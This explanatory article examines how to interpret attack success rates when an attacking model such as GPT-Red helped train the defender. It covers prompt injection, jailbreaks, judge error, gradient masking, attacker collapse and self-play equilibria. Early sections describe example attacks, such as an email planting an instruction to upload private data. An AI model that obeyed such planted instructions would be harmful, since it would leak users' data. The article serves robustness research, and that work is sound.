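# Measuring adversarial robustness when the attacker shaped the defender's training

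## What does an attack success rate measure, and what changes when the attacker helped train the model?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep working as its developers intend when someone feeds it inputs designed to make it fail. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, now partly automate their work on it. One model writes attacks, a second model trains on them, and the company reports the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that still succeed. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which announced an attacking model of the same name, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The low rate could therefore mean that the model resists such attacks whoever writes them, or that it has learned to cope with one particular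 attacker.

### The terms of a robustness test

The *defender* is the model or system whose resistance to attacks a test measures, here GPT-5.6. The *attacker* produces the attacks and may be a person, a search program or another language model such as GPT-Red.

Most tests of language models concern jailbreaks and prompt injections. A *jailbreak* is a user's attempt to get help that the model's developers want it to refuse, for example by steering a harmless conversation about debugging towards writing malware. A *prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow unauthorised instructions. A *direct* injection comes in the chat, as when a developer tells the model never to reveal a PIN and a user's message gets the model to reveal it. An *indirect* injection is contained in a web page, file or tool result. For example, an AI assistant might read an email with a planted instruction to upload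 the user's private data, and obey it.

A claim of robustness also needs a *threat model*, which specifies what an attacker may know and change, what resources it may use, and what counts as a success. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argued that without one, a claim is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind OpenAI's announcement, gives a typical example. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, could alter a single tool response or a small set of unprivileged files, could usually see the user's latest message, and had a limited number of trial runs against the defender. Success meant, for instance, getting the defender to leak simulated private data or delete a directory. An attacker who rewrote the user's own configuration files would be outside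 this threat model, so succeeding that way would not refute a claim made within it.

The *judge* is the program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. For the PIN, a line of code that searches the reply for the digits is enough. For a jailbreak, testers usually have another language model grade the reply.

The *attack success rate*, or ASR, is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attack succeeds. The choice of unit can change the rate a lot. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 7B Chat 160 plain requests with no jailbreak and sampled 50 replies to each at a high-randomness setting. They counted a request as a success if any reply passed the judge, and the rate was 83%. An earlier study that took one reply per request had reported 31% for the same model and requests. OpenAI's 0.05% is an average over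 all of GPT-Red's attempts, whereas Wallace and colleagues, in one of their experiments, count the test cases in which at least one attack succeeds. OpenAI also measured the 0.05% on *held-out* environments, meaning task settings kept out of training, but the attacker was the same GPT-Red.

Judges make mistakes, and at low rates the mistakes can swamp the signal. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

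$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. A judge with a 1% false-positive rate will report about 1% even for a defender that never fails. Missed successes distort in the other direction. When Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared three language-model judges with human labels on the same replies, the share of real successes they caught ran from 6% to 65%. With those judges a true rate of 10% would read as 0.6% or 6.5%, before any false alarms. A human audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found language-model judges no better than chance, on average, under the conditions of robustness tests. The problem becomes circular when the defender contains the judge. As Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems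 Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, pointed out, a defence that runs the tester's own judge internally and blocks whatever it flags will score as perfectly safe, whatever the judge overlooks.

### The worst case and the measured rate

*Adversarial training* means training a model on attacks generated to make it fail. Its standard objective comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who worked on image classifiers. Adapted to language models, it reads

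$$\min_\theta R(\theta), \qquad R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{a \in A(x)} L(\theta, x, a)\Big].$$

Here θ is the defender's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A task x is drawn from some distribution, A(x) is the set of attacks that the threat model permits on that task, and L is the loss, a score of how badly the defender does. If L is the probability that attack a succeeds, then R is the worst-case attack success rate. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the permitted attack that works best on each task. In the outer minimisation, the developer looks for parameters that keep even those attacks from working. Mądry and colleagues stressed that if the loss is small at the true maximum, it is small for every permitted attack, so the defender is secure even against permitted attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

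Nobody can compute that maximum for a large model, so a test puts one attacker f in its place. The attacker receives a task and returns one attack, f(x), and the tester measures

$$\hat{R}(\theta, f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(\theta, x, f(x))\big] \le R(\theta).$$

The inequality holds because f(x) is one of the permitted attacks and cannot do better than the best of them. One attacker's success rate is therefore a lower bound on the worst case, provided that the judge is right and the sample is large enough that chance has little effect. A high rate proves that the defender is weak, but a low rate could mean either that few successful attacks exist or that this attacker failed to find them. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, called the gap between R and R̂ the model's "obscurity" to the attacker.

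The gap can be very large or close to zero. Uesato and colleagues ran stronger attacks on several published image defences. One defence, which cleaned up images before classifying them, fell from 75% accuracy in its original evaluation to 0%. The same attacks did not push the accuracy of the classifier that Mądry's group had adversarially trained appreciably below the original 47%. Mądry's group had some evidence that their attacker came near the maximum. For several images, they started its search from 100,000 random points each, and the losses it reached clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that other attacks that follow the gradient of the loss would do little better.

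We have no comparable evidence for language models. An image attack has a natural limit, such as a maximum change to each pixel, but any text might elicit harmful output, and Rando and colleagues saw no meaningful way to bound the set of permitted jailbreaks. They also observed in early 2025 that human experts still found stronger attacks than automated search did. That has since changed in at least one setting. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red broke the older model GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios of an indirect-injection contest, against 13% for human testers. Because a stronger attacker gives a tighter lower bound, GPT-Red's result is a far tighter bound than the human one. It is still only a lower bound, and Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

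The measured rate is harder to interpret when the attacker f helped train the model. By definition, R̂ equals R minus the gap, and training against f lowers R̂. The same drop in R̂ can come from a lower R, which is what the developer wants, or from a wider gap, which helps only against f. An attacker that had no part in the training still gives only a lower bound on R, but the training has not specifically lowered that attacker's success rate.

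### Three ways for an attacker to enter the training

A *training attacker* is any attacker whose attacks the defender trained on. Developers use training attackers in three arrangements, and a low attack success rate supports a different conclusion in each.

The simplest way to train a defender is on a fixed set of old attacks, which stay the same as the defender improves. The developer collects attacks from human testers, from language models prompted to write them, or from incidents in real use, and rewards the model for resisting them. Wallace and colleagues argue that such sets are too small and that models quickly overfit to their patterns. A low success rate for these attacks shows that the defender can handle them and perhaps very similar ones.

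In another arrangement, the developer finishes training an attacker and then uses it to train the defender. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6, which trained on prompt injections generated by GPT-Red after GPT-Red's own training was complete. GPT-Red can keep writing new attacks, and it can refine an attack by trying it on the defender before submitting it, but its parameters no longer change. It was trained against OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, so it learned attacks that worked on those models. A falling success rate therefore shows the defender improving against an attacker that is no longer learning.

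The remaining arrangement is *self-play*, which trains attacker and defender models together, or one model in both roles, by having them play against each other. OpenAI produced GPT-Red this way. In each round, the training program picks a task, a defender and a malicious goal. The attacker tries out attacks on the defender and submits one, which the program checks against the threat model and inserts into the task. The attacker earns reward if the attack succeeds, the defender earns reward if it resists and finishes its original task, and both then update. An attacker trained this way is a *co-trained attacker*. GPT-Red was a co-trained attacker for the defenders in its own training, but only a training attacker for GPT-5.6.

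An attack success rate measured during self-play changes as the attacker and defender adapt to each other. In the runs that Wallace and colleagues describe, the rate dipped each time the defender learned to block a strategy, before the attacker moved on to another. A low rate at one moment may therefore mean that the defender is strong or that the attacker has not yet found its next strategy. Game theory addresses whether self-play eventually settles on a defender that no permitted attacker can exploit.

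There is some reason to prefer attacks that respond to the defender during training. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reviewed past results in image recognition and their own tests on language models. They concluded that training on precomputed attacks fails quickly once an attacker adapts, and that meaningful robustness had come only from optimising the attacks inside the training loop. Even then, they wrote, the robustness was limited to the space of attacks used in the optimisation.

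### A defender with one weak side

An *attack family* is a group of attacks that work by the same method, such as role-play or translation into another language. Suppose a defender blocks 99.9% of attacks from family A and 40% of attacks from family B. A training attacker that sends only A attacks has a success rate of 0.1%, and one that sends only B attacks has a success rate of 60%. One that sends nine A attacks for every B attack has a rate of about 6%. All three rates are accurate, but each depends as much on which attacks the attacker sends as on the defender. The worst-case rate is at least 60%.

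More testing with the first attacker does not reveal the weakness to B. Ten thousand A attacks yield about ten successes and a million yield about a thousand, so the estimate stays near 0.1% and only becomes more precise. More training with that attacker may not fix the weakness either. If another round cuts the success rate of A attacks to 0.01%, the developer can report a tenfold improvement while B attacks still succeed 60% of the time.

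An attacker rewarded for success has an incentive to switch from A to B once A stops working. This is a good part of the case for self-play, but it depends on the attacker being able to find B. Its threat model has to permit B, and it has to find a B attack at least once before any reward can reinforce the method. Attackers also get stuck. When Wallace and colleagues ran self-play with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks, which is one reason they moved to a varied population of defenders. They add that GPT-Red had less training on image-based attacks, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and jailbreaks.

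Gaps as wide as the one in the example occur in practice. MetaSecAlign is a language model trained to resist prompt injection. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 2% on the ready-made attacks in AgentDojo, a suite of tasks for AI agents. Nasr and colleagues kept the agentic setting but replaced the ready-made attacks with a search that adjusted its attacks to the model's responses, and the success rate rose to 96%.

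### Why this is worse than overfitting to a test set

A similar-looking problem is familiar in machine learning, where a model can score well on a test because its developers tuned it, directly or not, to the questions in that test. The remedy is to draw fresh questions from the same source. As Uesato and colleagues note, the average loss on a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss on new data, so any error comes from random sampling and shrinks as the sample grows. This works because future inputs come from the same source as the test and are not chosen based on the model's weaknesses.

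A real attacker arrives after the developer has finished the model, can probe it, and picks whatever works. In effect, the attacker chooses the test after seeing the model. New attacks from the training attacker therefore don't correct the estimate the way new questions correct an exam score. In the example above, newly written A attacks are held-out data in the ordinary statistical sense, but they again give 0.1%. Nasr and colleagues add that overfitting does more damage in security than elsewhere. A model that has overfitted to known cases in an ordinary task may still be partly useful on the rest, but in security an attacker can simply avoid the known cases.

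The difference between sampling and searching also matters for rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, and the system is excellent for most engineering purposes. But an adversary can search for the failing input instead of sampling at random, and once they find it, they can make the system fail whenever they like. Carlini and colleagues therefore call robustness a "negative goal", because a developer has to show that no permitted attack works, while testing can only show that the attacks someone tried failed.

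## How can a model resist its training attacker without being robust?

An attack can fail for reasons that have little to do with the defender's robustness. The defender may have learned to recognise a pattern in the training attacker's attacks. Training may have degraded the signal the attacker uses to search, or the attacker may have come to use only a few methods. The defender may also have lost its resistance to methods the attacker no longer uses. In each case, the measured attack success rate is low while other permitted attacks still work.

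These causes are hard to separate in language models. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences whose developers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but that alone doesn't explain why the original rates were low. The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category. The training attack there is a short formula, so researchers could change one part of it, retrain the classifier, and test the result with a stronger attack under the same limits. They usually report accuracy under attack, the share of attacked images that the classifier still labels correctly, so high accuracy means a low attack success rate.

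### One-step and multi-step attacks

The usual threat model lets an attacker change each pixel by at most a small amount ε, typically 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The attacker knows the classifier's parameters and can therefore compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction, brighter or darker, in which the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, uses this information once:

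$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and θ the classifier's parameters. Every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss rose in a straight line up to the limit, no permitted attack could raise it more.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps:

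$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The step size α is usually smaller than ε, and the projection Π moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within that limit. PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, so it can follow a loss that curves. It usually starts from a random point within the limit, and thorough testers restart it several times and keep the best result. An attack with N steps needs N gradients per image, which makes adversarial training roughly N times slower than ordinary training.

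Mądry and colleagues trained the same network in three ways on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and measured its accuracy with ε = 8:

| Trained on | No attack | One-step attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| One-step attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Multi-step attacks | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

A developer who tested only with the one-step attack would pick the classifier trained on one-step attacks, because the attack succeeds against it about 5% of the time. An attack that takes twenty smaller steps within the same limit succeeds 100% of the time.

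### Recognising the attack

The 95.1% in the table is higher than the same classifier's 90.3% on untouched images, so the attack reduced the classifier's errors instead of increasing them. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had already described this effect in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* and called it *label leaking*. They trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on a mixture of ordinary and FGSM-attacked photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with a thousand categories. On 50,000 images kept out of training, the classifier correctly classified 76.6% of the untouched images and 88.7% of the same images after an FGSM attack with ε = 8. A classifier without adversarial training scored about 38% under that attack.

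The FGSM formula contains the correct label y. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the attack changes the image in such a simple and predictable way that the classifier can learn to infer the label from the change. To check, they trained and tested with a one-step attack that doesn't use the correct label and instead pushes the image towards the category to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability. Accuracy under attack was then 72% to 73%, below the 77% on untouched images. The effect also vanished with multi-step attacks, presumably because their output is more varied.

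Label leaking is clearest when accuracy rises under attack, but a weaker leak can go unnoticed. The researchers re-examined an older classifier of handwritten digits and found that it leaked 79 labels in 10,000 test images. The attack caused far more errors than the leak removed, so the total error had looked normal. Held-out images don't expose the leak either, because the attack leaves the same pattern on new images. A language model could learn an attacker's phrasing habits in the same way.

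A network can also overfit to the size of the training attack, ε. Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that value, so they drew ε at random for each image.

Removing the leak did not make the classifier robust. Training on the least-likely-category attack raised accuracy against that attack from 29.5% to 73.9% at ε = 16, but raised accuracy against its multi-step version only from 0.7% to 1.5%.

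### Making the attacker's search fail

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, examined that same Inception v3 to find out why its resistance did not carry over. They pointed out that one-step training can reach a low loss with two very different classifiers. One kind of classifier is robust, with no damaging change anywhere within the limit. The other kind satisfies

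$$L(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

where x_adv is the output of the one-step attack and δ ranges over all permitted changes to the image. Damaging changes still exist, but the one-step formula doesn't find them. Training can arrive at this outcome because the attack depends on the defender's own gradient, so every adjustment to the defender also alters the attack. *Gradient masking* is the general name for a defence that makes the gradient useless to an attacker and leaves the weakness in place.

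Suppose an attacker may change one pixel by up to 8 levels, and the classifier misclassifies the image whenever that pixel is 3 to 6 levels darker. If training adds a small ripple to the loss right beside the pixel's original value, so that the loss rises there as the pixel gets brighter, the one-step attack brightens the pixel by 8 levels and fails. The classifier still misclassifies the image when the pixel is 3 to 6 levels darker.

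Tramèr and colleagues found that the one-step attack achieved 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack achieved on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on an adversarially trained one. The two attacks' directions were also less similar on the adversarially trained model, with a cosine similarity of 0.02, down from 0.13. The loss had become sharply curved close to each image. It had not simply become flat, since the average gradient was larger than before.

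The most useful evidence for a tester came from transferred attacks, which the researchers computed on one classifier and then used on another. A direct attack is computed on the target itself, so it should normally cause more errors. On the ordinary Inception v3 it did, causing 69.6% errors against 43.8% for attacks transferred from a related network, Inception v4. On the adversarially trained version, the direct attack caused 26.6% errors, barely more than the 22.0% without any attack, while the transferred attack caused 36.3% without using the defender's parameters. Attacks computed on the adversarially trained classifier were also weaker against Inception v4 than those computed on the ordinary one (31.1% errors against 39.2%). Adversarial training had therefore made attacks computed on the defender less effective, in addition to whatever resistance it gave the defender.

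Taking a small random step before the single gradient step was enough to escape the local distortion in the loss around the input, and it raised the adversarially trained classifier's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two ordinary gradient steps raised it to only 58.3%, so a random direction was a better first step than the gradient.

As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues also trained the defender on attacks computed on other, fixed classifiers, so it could not influence the strength of those attacks. One Inception v3 trained this way had an error rate of 33.4%, down from 40.8%, under the worst of 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in its training. Its error rate under the direct one-step attack rose from 26.6% to 43.3%, so a developer who measured only that attack would have concluded that the model had become less robust. The training did not protect against direct multi-step attacks.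 Their theorem covers only a future transferred attacker that is not much stronger, on average, than the fixed ones used in training.

A spoiled gradient is not the main concern for an attacker such as GPT-Red, which searches by trial and error, but the attacker still needs feedback from its attempts. Suppose training removed the near-misses that lead it towards a working attack but left the working attack in place. As with a spoiled gradient, the measured attack success rate would fall even though the model was still vulnerable.

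### An attacker with too few methods

The random move was useful in testing but worked badly in training. Tramèr and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier on the randomised one-step attack, and its accuracy rose above 90% against that attack but was 18.0% against 20-step PGD.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, traced failures of this kind to the narrow range of attacks used in training. In the randomised attack, each pixel moves by ε/2 in a random direction and then by ε/2 in the direction of the gradient, so it always ends up at −ε, 0 or +ε. Wong and colleagues changed one part of the recipe at a time, with ten training runs for each version, and tested the resulting digit classifiers with PGD. The original recipe gave an average accuracy of 35%, with a standard deviation of 36 points across runs. Starting each pixel at a random offset between −ε and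 +ε raised the average to 73%. Adding a full-sized gradient step to this wider start raised it to 86%, with a standard deviation below one point. The larger step did not help without the wider start.

The same thing happened on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8. One-step training from the unchanged image gave 0% accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts, while training from a random start gave 44%. Doubling the step size, which forces every pixel back to the edge of the permitted range, returned accuracy to 0%. All three classifiers scored 85% or 86% on untouched images, so those scores didn't show which two had failed.

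Wong and colleagues named this failure *catastrophic overfitting*. A classifier that had been reasonably robust loses all its resistance to PGD within a couple of passes through the training data. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows a run in which accuracy against ten-step PGD suddenly drops around the thirteenth pass, while accuracy against FGSM, the training attack, jumps on both training and test images. The paper describes this as overfitting to the weaker attack, which is different from overfitting to the training images. Someone measuring only FGSM accuracy would see the best result of the run just as the model lost its robustness to PGD.

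Detecting the failure takes little computation. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one small batch of training images after each pass and stopped training when accuracy dropped. With this check, the run that had started from unchanged images kept 39% accuracy against PGD, but its accuracy on unchanged images was 71% instead of 85%.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Wong and colleagues suspected that the training attack lacked variety. In the one-pixel example, an attacker that only tries changes of 8 levels up or down never trains the classifier on changes of 3 to 6 levels, so errors in that range can go uncorrected. Consistent with this, they found that when PGD attacked overfitted classifiers, its pixel changes fell more often between zero and the limit. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the failure to gradient masking, which a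 weak training attack allows. The two explanations are compatible, but according to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), the methods that prevent the failure do not adequately explain it. Fast training methods are still commonly tested on whether they avoid the failure, and *SORA* (2026) includes plain one-step training as a baseline for that comparison.

FGSM is narrow by design, but an attacker that learns can become narrow during training, which is called *attacker collapse*. Reward makes the attacker repeat whatever currently works, so it tries other methods less often and has fewer chances to be rewarded for them. When the defender finally blocks the method the attacker relies on, the attacker may no longer produce any alternative. Its success rate then falls and stays low, its attacks resemble one another, and an older copy of the attacker may do better than the current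 one. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues expected a related difficulty with learned generators of image attacks, which would need careful tuning so that neither the generator nor the classifier overpowered the other. They did not test this, and direct evidence of collapse comes from language-model self-play.

### Losing resistance to old attacks

A defender can also fix a weakness and later lose the fix. Neural networks that learn tasks one after another tend to get worse at the earlier ones, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Suppose a defender trains against attack family A until A succeeds 0.1% of the time. The attacker then switches to B, and training continues until B also succeeds 0.1% of the time. If no A attacks appeared in the second stage, A's success rate may have climbed back to 30%, even though the attacker's current attacks succeed only 0.1% of the time.

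*Defense without Forgetting* (2024) tested image classifiers on such sequences of attacks. With plain adversarial training, the classifiers forgot earlier attacks regardless of the sequence's length or order, and apparently forgot more when difficult attacks came before easy ones. Attacks of the same kind that differed only in strength could also cause forgetting. The natural remedy is to keep mixing old attacks into training, or to penalise changes in how the classifier responds to them. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) mixed in old attacks and found that adding a penalty helped to some extent. Such remedies involve a trade-off, since the method in *Defense without Forgetting* gave up some performance on new attacks to stay robust to old ones.

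A developer can easily detect forgetting by saving every generation of attacks and running all of them against each new version of the defender. When the defender is forgetting, the newest attacks succeed less often from one version to the next, while some older attacks succeed more often.

### Why training against a strong attack held up

Mądry's group trained a classifier against PGD, and it survived tests that exposed the other classifiers. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training, 45.8% under a 20-step attack, and 46.8% under a 30-step attack with a different loss function. Attacks transferred from an independently trained copy left 64.2% accuracy. They were therefore weaker than direct attacks, whereas stronger transferred attacks would have been a sign of gradient masking. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial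 Attacks and Defenses* (2018) cites an outside review in which this was the only defence that direct attacks did not break. Two years later, Wong and colleagues still described PGD training as empirically robust.

Surviving in this sense means that the reported number was about right. More than half of the attacked images still fooled the classifier.

A theorem by the mathematician John Danskin helps to explain why the strength of the training attack matters. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image, and suppose that a single change δ* causes it. Then, if the loss is smooth enough,

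$$\nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

A small training step that lowers the loss on the worst attack therefore lowers the worst-case loss. If the attack used in training is far from the worst, the step lowers the loss on that attack but is not guaranteed to lower the worst-case loss. Real networks do not satisfy the theorem's conditions exactly, and PGD finds only local maxima. But PGD reached similar losses from many random starting points, so Mądry and colleagues expected the conclusion to hold approximately. In their experiments, the worst-case loss did fall steadily.

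The results of Wong and colleagues complicate the advice to train against the strongest attack available. They trained a model for 12 minutes using a one-step attack with a random start and a slightly enlarged step, and it reached 46% accuracy against PGD. Seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups took 69 minutes and reached 51%. They concluded that a defender doesn't need a strong attacker during training, provided that the attacks span the whole threat model. Together with the failures above, this suggests that a training attack may be crude as long as it stays reasonably close to the worst case as the defender changes. The final test still has to be strong, because only PGD distinguished their good one-step classifiers from the broken ones.

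For small networks, they could also check how accurately PGD measured robustness. They trained two digit classifiers, one with PGD and one with their one-step attack. They then used an exact solver to find the share of images on which no change of up to 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, could cause an error. The solver found 96.7% for the PGD-trained classifier and 96.8% for the other, while PGD had measured 97.7% and 97.5%. PGD therefore overestimated robustness by about one percentage point or less. The solver could not handle larger changes or larger networks in a reasonable time.

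Training against a strong attack also requires a large enough defender. When Mądry's group trained small networks against PGD, some assigned every image to the same category. Kurakin and colleagues had tried training against multi-step attacks on ImageNet in 2016 without gaining any robustness, and suspected that they needed much larger models.

### Where the protection stopped

The protection covered little beyond the threat model used in training. On handwritten digits, the PGD-trained classifier withstood changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the limit used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply for slightly larger changes. Mądry and colleagues thought it also had considerable resistance to attacks under an ℓ₂ limit, which caps the overall size of the change and lets the attacker alter a few pixels a lot.

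Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compared a classifier trained against attacks that cap the change to each pixel with classifiers trained directly against ℓ₂ attacks or against ℓ₁ attacks, which cap the sum of all pixel changes. The first classifier had a lower loss under gradient-based ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ attacks than the classifiers trained against them. Much of that extra resistance came from gradient masking, however, and the directly trained classifiers seemed to be the robust ones. Even a strong training attack can therefore leave a defender with masked gradients.

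The network's first layer may explain how this happened. Mądry's group found that it used only 3 of its 32 filters, and that each of these worked as a threshold, outputting zero until a pixel was bright enough. A change of at most 0.3 cannot push a dark pixel over the threshold. A larger change can, but the filter's gradient is zero below the threshold, so following the gradient does not lead an attacker to that change.

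Training on several kinds of attack at once does not reliably solve the problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) frequently saw masked gradients when they trained digit classifiers on simple combinations of attacks, and they added a gradient-free attack to their tests. A later benchmark, MultiRobustBench, tested 16 defended models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. According to the survey in *Auto-ART* (2026), worst-case accuracy across those attacks was below random guessing.

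Progress within the original threat model has been real but slow. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 models for attacks that change each pixel by up to 8 levels. Their average accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.4%. The best model scored 75.3% under attack and 93.6% on untouched images, where the best ordinary classifier scored about six points higher. These results come nearly a decade after Mądry's, in a threat model far narrower than any a language model faces.

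A fixed benchmark can become a training attacker if developers tune their defences until AutoAttack fails. Croce and colleagues therefore invite outsiders to submit attacks designed for particular models, especially when AutoAttack flags a suspicious result. They aim to list the best known estimate of each model's robust accuracy on RobustBench, whichever attack produced it.

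## Does self-play training guarantee robustness to other attackers?

In theory, self-play can make a defender robust to every permitted attacker, including those it never trained against. This guarantee holds if training ends in an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The co-trained attacker's success rate would then be the highest that any permitted attacker could achieve. Experiments with language models have produced more robust defenders, but the researchers did not show that training had reached an equilibrium, and some outside attackers still succeeded much more often than the co-trained attacker.

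### What an equilibrium would guarantee

As before, R̂(θ, f) is the success rate of attacker f against defender θ. The game is *zero-sum* if one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Here the attacker wants R̂ to be as high as possible and the defender wants it to be as low as possible. A *best response* is a player's best choice against a fixed opponent:

$$f \in \arg\max_{f'} \hat{R}(\theta, f'), \qquad \theta \in \arg\min_{\theta'} \hat{R}(\theta', f).$$

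An *equilibrium* is a pair (θ*, f*) in which each player is a best response to the other. For every permitted attacker f and defender θ,

$$\hat{R}(\theta^*, f) \;\le\; \hat{R}(\theta^*, f^*) \;\le\; \hat{R}(\theta, f^*).$$

The middle term, v, is the *value* of the game. The left inequality means that no permitted attacker succeeds against θ* at a rate above v. The right inequality means that f* succeeds against every other defender at a rate of at least v, so no defender has a lower worst-case attack success rate than θ*.

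*Exploitability* measures how far a defender falls short of this:

$$E(\theta) = \max_{f} \hat{R}(\theta, f) - \min_{\theta'} \max_{f} \hat{R}(\theta', f) = R(\theta) - v.$$

An equilibrium defender has an exploitability of zero, but attacks may still succeed against it because the game's value, v, can be high. A developer can estimate the highest success rate any attacker could achieve against the finished defender by training a new attacker against it. If the permitted defenders include a model that refuses every request, that model wins the game despite being useless.

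### The theorem behind Self-RedTeam

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem about jailbreaks. In its method, Self-RedTeam, the same language model rewrites a request as the attacker and answers the rewritten request as the defender, and a reward model acts as the judge. In the theorem, an unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. According to the theorem, the defender answers every possible prompt safely at an equilibrium.

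To prove this by contradiction, suppose the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe answer to some prompt. An attacker that always sent this prompt would lower the score to −1, the minimum. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the equilibrium score would also be −1. But a defender that refused everything would score at least 0 against the same attacker. The defender could therefore do better by switching, so the pair would not be in equilibrium.

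The theorem promises a success rate of zero, where the general result promises only v, because the defender can always fall back on refusing. It depends on several assumptions:

- Training has reached an exact equilibrium. Liu and colleagues say that the theorem describes such an endpoint and does not guarantee that training converges to it.
- The attacker can switch to any prompt.
- The defender can refuse everything, and a refusal never scores below 0.
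- The two sides' rewards are exact opposites. The actual training adds rewards for following a required format and for preserving the intent of the original request.
- The judge is right, since "safe" means only that the reward model scored the answer at 0 or above.

Liu and colleagues treat the extra rewards as constraints on the permitted attackers and defenders, and argue that the theorem then applies unchanged. But the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, and one of the constraints is that the defender must not refuse harmless requests. Assuming that some permitted defender is safe on every prompt would repair the proof, but much of what a developer wants to find out is whether a useful model can be that safe.

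The proof also assumes that each prompt has a fixed answer, but language models usually sample their answers. With sampling, the same argument shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. The argument alone therefore doesn't rule out a prompt that draws an unsafe answer (worth −1) a third of the time and an answer worth +1 otherwise, because its average score would be +0.33.

### A game with three attack families

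Suppose there are three attack families, A, B and C, and the defender can prepare for only one at a time. Attacks from that family never succeed, and attacks from the other two succeed 60% of the time.

| Defender prepares for | A succeeds | B succeeds | C succeeds | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| One of the three at random | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

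Suppose the two sides train in turns. The attacker uses A, so the defender prepares for A and the success rate falls to 0%. The attacker then switches to B and succeeds 60% of the time until the defender prepares for B. The same happens with C, and then the attacker can return to A. After each defender update, the current attacker's measured success rate is 0%, but the defender's worst case is still 60%.

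The best defender picks one of the three preparations at random for each attack, without the attacker knowing which. An attack from any family then faces the matching preparation a third of the time and succeeds in 60% of the other cases, so it succeeds 40% of the time overall. No defender can do better, because an attacker that picks its family at random succeeds 40% of the time against every preparation. The value of the game is therefore 40%, and a defender with a single preparation has an exploitability of 20 percentage points. A developer who compared the two defenders by how often their own training attackers succeed would choose the worse one, because its rate is 0% and the better defender's is 40%.

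The game exaggerates how much preparing for one family of attacks conflicts with preparing for another. A real model can often learn to resist several families at once, in which case a cycle need not arise. The game fits best where learning to resist one family weakens resistance to another, as in the catastrophic forgetting that researchers have measured in image classifiers.

### Why training may miss the equilibrium

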